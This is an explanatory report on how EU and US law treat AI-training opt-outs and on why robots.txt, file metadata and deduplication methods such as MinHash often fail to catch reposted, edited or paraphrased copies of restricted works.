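# Enforcing data-use restrictions when training content is paraphrased, cropped or re-encoded

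## What a training restriction covers and how content reaches a model

A training restriction is a declaration by a rights holder, such as an author, publisher or photographer, that others may not use a work to train AI models, or may do so only on certain terms. Developers train large models on text and images, often billions of items, that programs called crawlers collect from the web. A restriction therefore has an effect only if somebody notices it before the model is finished. This is difficult because people repost, crop, compress, translate and rewrite works, and the copies usually appear without the declaration.

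The usual form of restriction is the opt-out, under which anyone may use the work unless the rights holder objects. The European Union has put an opt-out into law and attached duties to it for AI developers.

### The EU rule

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to let people copy "lawfully accessible" works for text and data mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The permission does not apply where rights holders have "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. EU lawyers call this opt-out a reservation of rights.

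The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and correlations. Keller (2024), in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, a brief for the think tank Open Future, reads this as including AI training and notes that EU legislators have since confirmed the reading. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (an adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges) at the EU's highest court, agreed in November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the case, he considers training on protected works generally free under the mining exception. But he thought the question hypothetical in that case, and in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) he reserves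 the right to refine his views on such points later.

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a copyright policy. According to the European Commission's published text of the provision, *Article 53*, they must in particular "identify and comply with, including through state-of-the-art technologies," reservations made under Article 4. Providers therefore have to look for reservations as well as obey the ones they come across.

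Under Article 4, rights holders reserve the use of a *work*, and an article or photograph remains the same work on somebody else's website. But most signals that rights holders use apply to a web address. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) surveyed 3,445,751 reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. In every country, more than 93% of the opt-outs relied mainly on robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may fetch from a site, or on a line added to that file. Keller calls such signals location-based. Unit-based signals, which apply to an individual work through metadata in the file or a registry entry, fit Article 4's concept of a work more closely.

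The text does not settle how hard a provider must look for copies. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these providers concentrates on crawling. According to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, signatories' crawlers should follow robots.txt and other machine-readable protocols, should not get around technical barriers, and should exclude websites known for persistent commercial infringement. A crawler can follow all of these rules and still collect a photograph reposted on a blog. Lawenda points out that following the Code is not the same as complying with copyright law. A signatory could therefore still be liable for using that copy.

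The law also assumes that the rights holder sets the opt-out, but often someone else does. Lawenda found opt-outs on 45,837 of the surveyed sites, ranging from 0.70% of sites in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Default settings chosen by platforms and hosting companies produced between 15% and 78% of these opt-outs, depending on the country. Site owners also often do not hold the rights in what they publish. A freelance photographer, for example, cannot edit the robots.txt of the newspaper that prints her picture.

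It remains open whether a default counts as the rights holder's own decision. A Hamburg appeal court treated an image agency's reservation as that of the photographer whose picture it licensed, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on the case on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The required form of a reservation also varies by country. For online works, German law recognises only machine-readable reservations, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law does not require any particular form.

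### Contracts, licences and the United States

A website's terms of use can also forbid scraping or training. The directive prevents contracts from overriding some of its exceptions, but not Article 4, so such terms can prohibit mining that Article 4 would otherwise permit. However, the terms bind only people who agreed to them, and a developer who gets the article from a third site has never accepted the newspaper's terms.

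Under a licence, by contrast, the rights holder gives everyone permission in advance, on conditions. The Creative Commons licences, for instance, may require credit to the author or rule out commercial use. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, left Wikipedia out of their training collection because its licence requires credit and the sharing of adapted material on the same terms. The Wikimedia Foundation told them that a general notice to customers would not be enough.

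US copyright law has no counterpart to Article 4(3). Developers there rely on fair use, a defence that courts weigh case by case, and an opt-out alone does not decide the outcome. Bommarito and colleagues argue that a contract claim could survive even if training is fair use, though lawyers disagree about when US copyright law overrides such claims. In practice, an American opt-out is closer to a request, sometimes backed by a contract.

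### From web page to model

Suppose a newspaper whose robots.txt bars AI crawlers publishes a 500-word article about a flood, with a press photograph of a rescue boat. A news aggregator reposts the article and a travel blog reposts the photograph, and neither site restricts anything.

The path to a model starts with the crawl. Many developers use the archive of Common Crawl, an organisation whose crawler collects pages across the web and skips sites that block it. The crawl is the first point where anyone can check a restriction, and the check applies to the web address. The crawler therefore stays away from the newspaper's own site but can still collect the same content from the aggregator or the blog. Keller describes this gap, where a crawler obeys robots.txt on one site and collects the same content from another. Barbara Rasin, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal,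 gives the example of an artist who opts out on her own website and whose pictures then appear on Instagram.

Software then extracts the running text from each page, removing menus, advertisements and code, or stores an image with its caption. This step can easily remove a restriction written into the page's code or into a notice at the bottom. Developers can prevent this by keeping records. Bommarito and colleagues store the original files and their provenance alongside the extracted text for more than 132 million documents, but they chose their sources one by one, which makes this much easier than it would be with a general web crawl.

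Filtering then removes spam, unwanted languages and pages that look poorly written. Deduplication finds groups of duplicates and keeps one item from each. The second check, which looks at the content, belongs around this point, because a developer who already compares documents with each other could also compare them with a list of restricted works. If the developer respected the newspaper's robots.txt, the crawl contains only the aggregator's copy, and nothing in the crawl marks it as restricted. The reference copy therefore has to come from outside, for instance from a registry. If the crawl does contain both versions, deduplication may well keep the aggregator's copy.

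Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages as cleaner prose, or as questions and answers, and train on the result. The flood article can lose nearly all of its original wording at this stage, so a check that relies on wording has to run before the rewriting.

During training, software splits the text into short pieces called tokens and repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. The third check comes after training, too late to keep a document out. Someone examines the finished model's behaviour for signs that a particular document was in the training data. Rasin argues that honouring an opt-out at this stage would mean retraining the model, which makes the test more useful as evidence in a dispute than for preventing use.

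### Kinds of alteration

Between the newspaper's site and the training set, the article and the photograph can change in four broad ways.

| Alteration | The news article | The press photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-encoding | The same words as a PDF or plain text | The same picture, resized or saved at lower quality |
| Cropping or excerpting | Three paragraphs quoted in a blog post | The boat cut out of the wider scene |
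| Light editing | A new headline, some words swapped, a sentence dropped | Colours adjusted, a logo added |
| Paraphrase or translation | The story retold in new sentences, or in Hungarian | The scene redrawn, or generated anew from a description |

Re-encoding, excerpting and light editing leave runs of identical words or most of the same picture to compare with the original. Paraphrase and translation may leave only the meaning. These changes are not strictly ordered by difficulty, though, since a single quoted sentence may be harder to trace than a complete article with fifty words changed. Real copies also combine them, as when someone screenshots a cropped photograph and posts it with a caption across the bottom.

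### Why paraphrase is legally different

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts or ideas. TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, contains this rule, and both European and American law apply it. Anyone may report that the river rose four metres and that the boat rescued eleven people, but copyright protects the reporter's sentences and the way she put them together. In the photograph, it protects choices such as the framing, the light and the moment, but a second photographer on the same bridge may take her own picture of the same boat.

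A re-encoded or lightly edited copy keeps the protected expression, and so does an excerpt unless it is very short. A translation generally keeps it too, even if it shares no words with the original, and international copyright law gives authors control over translations of their work. Paraphrase is harder to judge. Rewriting the flood article sentence by sentence, with the same structure and telling details, may still copy its expression. But if someone notes the facts in the article and writes a fresh report from them, that report is a different work and the newspaper's restriction does not cover it.

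Szpunar's opinion recently tried to draw this line. The case concerns answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and a special right for press publishers, so it does not decide the question for copyright or for training. In his view, that right protects only a publication's specific form of expression. Whether an answer reproduces a publication depends partly on whether it only relates facts or reuses the form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paraphrasing alone does not exempt an answer from the law. The Hungarian publisher's one example is a Gemini summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Szpunar thinks it probably does not meet the test for reproduction. The summary gave the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

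This is a problem for enforcing restrictions by matching meaning. A program that can recognise the flood article in completely new words may also flag a rival newspaper's independent report of the same flood. A similarity score does not distinguish the reworded article, which may be a disguised copy, from the independent report, which anyone is free to use.

It also matters who did the paraphrasing. If an outsider wrote a fresh report and the developer collected it, the newspaper has no claim to that report. If the developer downloaded the restricted article and had a language model rewrite it, the developer copied the original first. Article 4 is an exception for copying, so the reservation applies to that first copy, however different the rewritten text looks. The copy can be hard to prove, because the rewritten text may be all that survives.

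### Measuring whether a check works

Any check on content or on a finished model can miss a real copy or report one that is not there. *Recall* is the share of true copies that the check finds. *Precision* is the share of reported matches that are correct. The *false-positive rate* is the share of unrelated items that the check reports as matches. In a test on a finished model, it is the share of documents the model was not trained on that the test reports as training data.

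Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, but a method with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision. Suppose a method for finding copies of the flood article has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On a test set of 1,000 copies and 1,000 unrelated pages, it reports 900 copies and one unrelated page, so its precision is 900/901, or 99.9%. On a million crawled pages that contain 100 copies, the same method reports 90 copies and about 1,000 unrelated pages, so its precision falls to 90/1,090, or about 8%. Precision falls because copies are much rarer in the crawl, so a precision figure means little unless one knows the mix of items in the test.

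Recall is hard to measure for a related reason: the misses are among the very many items that the method did not report. Lawenda's survey shows this difficulty in a simpler task, detecting whether a site opts out. The classifier flagged 121 sites in a sample of 300 that was chosen to include many opt-outs. Compared with labels that a language model had produced separately, it had one wrong flag and no misses, which gives a precision of 99.2%, a false-positive rate of 1 in 180 and a recall of 100%. Lawenda then searched sites without a detected opt-out for relevant words, had 100 of the hits labelled, and found one miss. Because opt-outs are so rare, that one miss lowered the recall he could vouch for to 76%.

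## Restrictions attached to web addresses and files

A crawler can detect a signal attached to a web address before or during the download, but software can read a signal inside a file only after downloading the file.

### Signals at the web address

Robots.txt, the oldest of these signals, is a plain text file at the root of a site. Each group of lines starts with a crawler's name and lists the paths that crawler may or may not fetch. For example, the lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` bar OpenAI's training crawler from the whole site. A compliant crawler fetches this file before any page and follows the group with its own name or, if there is none, the general group marked with an asterisk. When several rules match a page, the one with the longest path applies.

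A site therefore has to name every AI crawler it wants to keep out, unless it is willing to shut out search engines too. The name must match exactly, so rules for Anthropic's older crawler names have no effect on its current one, ClaudeBot, according to PPC Land. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey of about 500 news publishers by the news media's technical standards body, found that 38.1% barred GPTBot, but only 13.4% barred DeepSeek's crawler and 6.3% barred one for xAI's Grok. Few publishers can have meant to bar OpenAI but allow xAI, so many of these lists are probably out of date. A partial list can also fail in court. Lawenda cites a 2024 Amsterdam judgment that found a robots.txt excluding only certain AI crawlers insufficient.

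A robots.txt file cannot block a crawler. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that bots comply less as the rules get stricter, and that some pose as other bots with fewer restrictions. Abu-Fadel (2026) gives weaker evidence in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. In data covering more than 50 publisher properties, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly a billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That is still as many as 1,000 requests for the file per property per day, and a crawler that has read the file once can fetch thousands of pages under the same rules.

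In September 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, introduced Content Signals, which let a site state how its pages may be used after they are fetched. A site adds a line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` to its robots.txt. A third category, `ai-input`, covers feeding a page to a model while it answers a question. Under Cloudflare's policy, a site that leaves out a category expresses no preference about it. A developer has to do more to comply with these signals than with a ban on crawling. The crawler may fetch the page for a search index, so the developer has to keep the `ai-train=no` with the page until somebody assembles a training set, perhaps months later.

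The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) directly addresses Article 4. Publishers developed it in a community group of the web standards body W3C, but it is not a formal W3C standard. A site can put a file called `tdmrep.json` in a fixed folder, send a header with each page, or add a tag to the page's code. A value of 1 reserves text and data mining, and an optional link leads to licence terms. *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a comparison by the opt-out tool company Spawning, objects that a miner has to check several places and work out which one takes priority. Lawenda found TDMRep files with an opt-out on only 1 to 173 domains per country, so this problem rarely arises.

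### The shared signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single robots.txt entry against AI training. The same day Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, told a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, that he had submitted the specification there. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, gives the draft's own example:

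```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This entry disallows training on everything except the press kit. It specifies a use where robots.txt normally specifies a crawler, but otherwise keeps the existing syntax, so software that already parses robots.txt can read it. Like Content Signals, it governs how developers use pages and does not restrict crawling.

| Company | Promise | Date |
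| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Honour the signal as it crawls | 1 February 2027 |
| Google | Support the signal, and also keep the site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Implement the signal alongside its existing crawler controls | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Support the signal; work has already started | None given |

Microsoft will also retire two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, that sites have used to opt out of its AI products. Rijo gives the date as 1 March 2027 and Abu-Fadel as 1 February, so a site that relies on the tags should switch by the earlier date.

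Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the specification is an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which has no formal standing at the IETF. The IETF's working group on AI preferences has adopted two other drafts. One defines terms such as "AI training". The other, Illyes and Thomson's *AI Preference Attachment* (2026), lets a site state its preferences in a header or in a robots.txt line called `Content-Usage`. Cooper thinks Kelley's version may still become the standard in practice because the companies behind it are so large. She also notes that it has no matching preference for search, even though Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market.

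Meta has not committed to the signal. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, Google will apply the shared entry only where a site has no rule for Google-Extended, its existing training control. A forgotten line that allows Google-Extended would therefore presumably override a new refusal. The most serious gap, pointed out by Paul Bannister of Raptive (quoted by Abu-Fadel), is that the companies have not promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. A developer could honour the signal with its own crawler and still train on the same pages from someone else's archive.

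### Signals inside the file

A photographer can write the restriction into the picture file. The IPTC's photo metadata standard has a field called Data Mining, with values such as "Prohibited" and "Prohibited for Generative AI/ML training", which is stored as text in a format called XMP. IPTC (2025) recommends the field in its opt-out guidance because the restriction moves with the file, and a newspaper can publish agency pictures under each agency's own terms without extra work.

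The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a format for a *manifest*, a signed record of a file's origin and edits that is cryptographically linked to the file. A companion specification lets the rights holder add a statement that allows, refuses or sets conditions on AI training, generative training and data mining. The signature makes it hard to alter the statement unnoticed, but anyone can delete the whole manifest. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which treats a missing manifest as no evidence either way.

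To use either format, a developer has to download the whole file and read its metadata before resizing or converting the picture. Spawning counts the download as a cost to the site, which pays for the traffic even if the developer then discards the file.

### How the two copies lose their restriction

When the aggregator copies the words of the flood article, the restriction is not copied with them. The newspaper could add a TDMRep tag to each page and a notice at the bottom, but neither is part of the article's text, so a crawler that obeys every rule on the aggregator's site still collects the article.

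This kind of loss is probably typical. Lawenda found that sites on a list of the most popular web addresses opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites in the same country. Among 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3% opted out, against 0.70% of German sites overall. When somebody reposts a well-known newspaper's article on an ordinary website, the text usually moves from a group of sites where opting out is fairly common to one where it is very rare.

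Suppose the photographer filled in the press photograph's Data Mining field. The travel blogger saves the picture and uploads it to the blog, whose software makes a smaller version and drops the metadata. A crawler that checks the new file finds no restriction. It would find none in a screenshot either, because a screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata.

The most detailed test of platforms, IPTC's *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019), is now old. IPTC members uploaded pictures with many metadata fields filled in and checked which fields remained. Unsplash, Pexels and Pixabay removed the metadata. Behance kept it, and Dropbox and Google Drive passed on the original file. Pictures saved from Facebook kept a few rights-related fields in older formats but lost the XMP block. Because the Data Mining field is part of XMP, a picture could keep some of its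 rights information but lose its Data Mining restriction. In a test from around 2024, Spawning confirmed that X and Pinterest removed C2PA manifests.

Many pictures have no metadata even on the sites that first publish them. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) samples the main photograph from recent articles at news publishers around the world. In November 2026 it analysed 7,350 images from 477 publishers. Only 9.9% of the images had any IPTC metadata, and 0.54% had a C2PA manifest. IPTC's separate list for the Data Mining field shows the field at 14 of 547 publishers.

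These figures combine pictures that lost their metadata with pictures that never had any, and IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) says the two are hard to tell apart. The sample probably makes publishers look better than they are, because main photographs are the most likely to come from an agency with the credit intact. The same page compares the results with a 2018 study by the company IMATAG. The share of editorial images with no metadata at all was 80% in 2018 and 89.3% in September 2026, although the two studies sampled differently. Publishers can fix the problem. For example, the share of *USA Today* images with credit information rose from 0% in 2019 to 95% in 2026. But over Metawatch's first four runs, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, while eighteen went from some to none.

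### Whose wish a signal expresses

The examples so far assume that the newspaper chose its own robots.txt. To find out who set each opt-out, Lawenda crawled every domain Common Crawl recorded for each country, compared the signals with the templates of known platforms, and looked for byte-identical files.

The Czech Republic has the highest share of opt-outs set by defaults, 78%, and almost all of these come from Shoptet, an e-commerce platform. About 60% of Czech Shoptet shops have the line `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. In archived copies of 25 shops, the line appeared on 23 between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which fits a single software release. Without this default, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Shopkeepers can change the setting, but only about 1% have a line that permits every use.

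Hardly any site owners turn on an opt-out when they have to do it themselves. Between 0.32% and 2.09% of the sites Cloudflare serves used its ready-made robots.txt, and 0.19% of sites built with Squarespace used the equivalent setting.

An opt-out on a Czech online shop is weak evidence that its owner objects to AI training, and the absence of one on a Squarespace portfolio is weak evidence that the photographer consents. A missing opt-out is even weaker evidence of consent when a travel blogger reposts a press photograph, because the blogger has no right to license it. Article 4 nonetheless treats the absence of an opt-out as permission. If courts decide that a default cannot count as the rights holder's own reservation, a large share of existing opt-outs would lose their legal effect.

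Lawenda's starting list, from Common Crawl, also misses some opt-outs because Common Crawl leaves out sites that block its crawler. He therefore drew another 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry. Among reachable sites, 4.78% of those missing from Common Crawl's list opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on it. He estimates that the list misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

### Applying current rules to old crawls

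Much of the text that developers use predates these signals. OpenAI announced the name GPTBot only in August 2023, while Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008. The Swiss team behind Apertus, an open language model released in 2025, applied new opt-outs to old pages. According to the model's technical report, the team ranked web domains by how much text they supplied and fetched the robots.txt files of the largest ones in January 2025. It then went through crawls dating back to 2013 and deleted any content that those files closed to AI crawlers. The team estimated that this removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

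This gives a newspaper that opted out in 2024 some control over articles from 2015, which an ordinary crawl would not. But the method still works by address, so it deletes the flood article from the newspaper's pages and keeps the aggregator's copy. It also treats a missing file as permission, so a magazine that closed in 2018 and took its site offline has no way to object. If a domain has changed hands, the new owner's robots.txt governs the old owner's writing. The result also depends heavily on the snapshot date. The January 2025 files predate Shoptet's default, while a snapshot from October 2026 would have removed years of product pages from thousands of shops because of one company's software update.

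### Reservations in ordinary language

Many rights holders have simply written their restrictions into their terms of use. The central dispute in the Hamburg case is whether a restriction written this way counts as "machine-readable". The photographer Robert Kneschke brought the case against LAION, a German non-profit that published a very large list of image links for AI training. In 2021 LAION downloaded one of his pictures from an image agency whose terms forbade automated collection.

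LAION won in the lower court in 2024, but the judges remarked in passing that a statement in natural language may well be machine-readable. On appeal, LAION argued that a reservation qualifies only if software can find it, understand it and classify it without risk of error. The Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025. According to Lawenda, it called the question disputed, said the legal requirement was open to any technology, and listed robots.txt and TDMRep among the forms under discussion.

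Paul Keller, in Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, reads the judgment as requiring a reservation that software can act on in practice, not merely parse. He adds that courts judge such cases by the technology of the time, which here means 2021. A language model in 2026 can read a page of terms and report whether it forbids training, so the same reservation might succeed against a more recent download. However, Spawning warned around 2024 that models sometimes produce false information, and few rights holders want their legal terms followed only most of the time. Keller concludes that automated compliance needs a shared vocabulary, because Content Signals, TDMRep, C2PA and the others each define their terms separately.

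Lawenda's data suggest that finding these sentences is feasible. His software flagged 59 terms pages as containing an opt-out, and a language model labelling them separately confirmed 54. Such opt-outs are also rare. Even in Germany, where 67.8% of sites link to a terms page, counting opt-outs that appear only on those pages would add about 5% to the total. However, the number of sites is a poor measure of how much content is affected, since one image agency can hold millions of photographs.

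### Should the restriction sit with the address or the work?

Besides robots.txt, the EU's Code of Practice covers protocols "generally agreed" in EU-level discussions, and the European Commission has been trying to draw up a list of them. Its first workshop, in June 2026, ended in disagreement. In *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post for a website of the technology trade association CCIA, Boniface de Champris argues that a restriction in a file can be altered, often disappears and cannot reliably show who owns the work. He says that requiring TDMRep or the C2PA companion format would fragment the web and raise costs, and that the Commission should leave improvements to bodies such as the IETF. Address-based signals such as robots.txt also have a practical advantage, because a crawler can check robots.txt once for a whole site and never download what it may not use.

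Metawatch supports the claim that metadata disappears, but that also helps the creators' case. The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for training only with permission, accepts in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that metadata disappears. He adds that an address-based opt-out covers a domain, while the work is in many other places. His own music is on social networks and streaming services, and in recordings by other groups whose websites he does not run. OpenAI made a similar concession in a 2024 position paper, calling robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the sites where their work appears.

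The industry's objection is a stronger argument against relying on metadata alone than for ignoring metadata that is still there, because a crawler that reads the Data Mining field will catch some photographs that robots.txt misses. Neither signal helps with the aggregator's article or the blogger's stripped photograph. To catch those, somebody would have to keep a registry of restricted works and scan training data for copies, and Newton-Rex doubts that automatic recognition is good enough to catch modified versions.

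## Matching copied, edited and excerpted text

Developers could also use their existing deduplication software to look for copies of restricted works. How well this would work depends on how the copy differs from the original.

### Identical documents and identical passages

The method that takes the least computation is to hash each document, which means computing a short code from all its characters. Identical texts always get the same code, and different texts practically never do, so a program can find exact copies by sorting the codes. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) used hashing in *RefinedGAW* to reduce 786 million texts extracted from 26 crawls of German university websites to 111 million. The company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that hashing cut 245 billion web pages to 97 billion documents.

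An exact hash fails to match copies that differ by even one character. *CMASS* (2026), a study of a large training collection, found two groups of documents with the same visible text that counted as different because of a single whitespace character. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliWeb v1*, avoids this problem by converting text to lower case and collapsing runs of spaces before hashing. In HPLT, a multilingual collection, 17.3% of the Somali documents were exact duplicates even though the publishers had already cleaned it. Changing case and spacing does not help when an aggregator gives the flood article a new headline.

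Hashing smaller pieces of a document helps find copies that have been partly edited. CCNet, a widely used pipeline for Common Crawl, splits documents at line breaks and hashes each piece, so an article with a new headline still matches in every unchanged paragraph. The Dolma collection records its paragraphs in a Bloom filter, a compact row of bits that all start at 0. To add a paragraph, the program uses several hash functions to pick positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To look a paragraph up, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the paragraph is certainly new, and if all are 1, it has probably been added before, though other paragraphs may have set those bits. A larger filter makes such errors rarer.

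A Bloom filter stores no text, so a match does not show which work the paragraph came from. An enforcement system would need a separate record to check the match or notify the rights holder.

Suffix arrays find repeated passages wherever they begin and end. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. This places copies of a passage next to each other, so a program can find them by comparing neighbouring entries. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes this as the last of three deduplication stages, after exact hashing and a search for near-duplicates. The last two stages reduced 12.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

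In principle, a suffix array would find three paragraphs of the flood article copied into a blog post. The Olmo team uses suffix arrays to delete boilerplate, such as menus and legal notices, and splits the corpus into 56 parts to make the computation manageable. A program that processes each part separately cannot match an article in one part with a quotation in another. A developer enforcing restrictions could solve this by putting the restricted works in every part.

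### Measuring similarity with shingles

To find a copy with small changes, a program measures how much of two texts is the same. It breaks each document into shingles, which are short runs of consecutive words or characters. The sentence "The river rose four metres overnight near the bridge" has five 5-word shingles, starting with "The river rose four metres" and "river rose four metres overnight". The program then divides the number of shingles the two documents share by the number of distinct shingles in either. The result, their Jaccard similarity, is 1 for identical sets of shingles and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

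The 500-word flood article has 496 5-word shingles, assuming none repeats. Suppose the aggregator's editor changes one word in every 20. Each changed word belongs to five shingles, so the 25 changes alter 125 shingles and leave 371 unchanged. The edited copy also has 496 shingles, so the two versions together contain 496 + 496 − 371 = 621 distinct shingles. Their similarity is 371/621, or about 0.60. Most pipelines treat documents as duplicates only at 0.8 or above, so they would miss this copy, even though 95% of its words are unchanged and a reader would recognise it.

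The similarity score depends heavily on where the changes fall. Replacing twelve scattered words lowers it to 0.78, while replacing twelve adjacent words destroys only 16 shingles and leaves it at 0.94. Added text also lowers the score. If an aggregator copies the whole article word for word and adds 125 words of its own, the similarity falls just below 0.8.

Small edits reduce similarity more in short texts than in long ones. A 40-word photo caption has 36 five-word shingles, and changing two separate words in the middle reduces its similarity to 0.57.

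### MinHash and banding

A billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, shrinks each document to a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest one for each document.

The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because each distinct shingle in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents' smallest numbers match exactly when that shingle occurs in both. The flood article and its edited copy share 371 of their 621 distinct shingles. The program finds the smallest number under each of, say, 64 hash functions and stores the 64 results as the document's signature. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates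 the similarity, with a standard error of about 0.06 for these two articles.

This makes each comparison cheap but leaves the number of pairs unchanged. Locality-sensitive hashing deals with that by cutting each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers. The program compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band, and it can find those pairs by sorting. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) derives the chance that a pair with similarity *s* passes this test:

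1. The signatures agree at one given position with probability *s*.
2. They agree on all *r* numbers in a given band with probability *s*^*r*.
3. They differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − *s*^*r*.
4. They differ somewhere in every one of the *b* bands with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.
5. They therefore agree on at least one whole band with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, used 8 bands of 8 rows to remove duplicates from a collection of Polish texts published between 1800 and 1918. With these settings the program compares a pair with similarity 0.9 with probability 0.99, and a pair with similarity 0.8 with probability 0.77. It therefore misses almost a quarter of the pairs that only just count as duplicates. Further down, the chance drops steeply:

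| Copy of the 500-word article | Shared shingles / different shingles | Similarity | Chance that the program compares the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 20-word sentence rewritten | 472 / 520 | 0.91 | 99% |
| One word in every 20 changed | 371 / 621 | 0.60 | 12% |
| Whole article on a 1,000-word page | 496 / 996 | 0.50 | 3% |
| 250 words quoted on a 1,000-word page | 246 / 1,246 | 0.20 | 0.002% |

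In the last case half the article is on the page, but the program would compare only about one such pair in 54,000.

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) says MinHash finds "paraphrased or lightly altered content". The arithmetic supports this for sufficiently light edits, but changing every fifth word leaves no 5-word shingle (a run of five consecutive words) intact. Paraphrase usually changes more than that, so recognising it takes methods that compare meaning.

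### What current pipelines would do with the edited article

Adding bands makes the program compare more pairs, and adding rows makes it compare fewer. The choice of shingle matters at least as much as the number of bands and rows. The table shows the results of applying four recent pipelines' settings to the copy with one word in 20 changed.

| Pipeline | Shingle | Bands × rows | Similarity of the edited copy | Chance of comparison |
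| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish historical texts (Kocur, 2026) | 5 words | 8 × 8 | 0.60 | 12% |
| *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web collection | 5 words | 14 × 8 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Somali web texts (Dahir, 2026) | 3 words | 16 × 4 | 0.74 | over 99% |
| Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web texts, by Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 5 characters | 14 × 8 | about 0.86 | 99% |

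Dahir's settings would almost certainly lead to a comparison, but he then computes the exact similarity and requires at least 0.8, so the edited article would be kept as a separate document. Only Alrashed and Orabona's pipeline would probably treat it as a duplicate. Changing a five-letter word alters only about nine of the article's roughly 3,000 five-character shingles, but unrelated texts in the same language also share many of these strings. Longer shingles are less likely to match between unrelated texts, but each edit alters a larger share of them. *Blu-WERP* uses runs of 13 tokens, and if each token were a whole word, the edited copy's similarity would be only about 0.2.

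A developer can miss fewer matches by using more numbers per document, which takes fairly little extra computing. The search in *CMASS* uses 73 bands of 7 numbers, or 511 per document, and compares 99.8% of pairs with similarity 0.7. It then calculates the exact similarity of each pair it compares, which removes the false matches that banding lets through. The same settings would compare the flood article, with its 5-word similarity of 0.60, about 87% of the time.

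Developers chose these matching methods for deduplication, which *FineWeb2* describes as a way to make training more efficient and improve model performance. In deduplication, a missed duplicate wastes a little computing time, and a false match removes one document out of billions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection accepts some false matches in return for speed and sometimes skips the final check for very long documents or very repetitive groups. In enforcement, a missed copy means that the model trains on a restricted work, and a false match excludes somebody else's page, such as a rival newspaper's report of the same event.

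Enforcing a restriction should also remove every copy, but these pipelines keep one and choose it without regard to restrictions. Kocur and Dahir keep the longest version, Alrashed and Orabona keep the one their program processes first, and Reflection ranks documents by source and quality.

Copying can even make a document more likely to be selected for training. Alrashed and Orabona found that more than 40% of the tokens in the main Arabic web collections were duplicated between sources, and they treat a document's presence in several collections as a sign of quality. A model trained on these shared documents scored 4.5% higher than one trained on the best single Arabic collection. Under this rule, a newspaper article would be more likely to enter the training set if several research groups had collected it, whether from the newspaper or from a repost.

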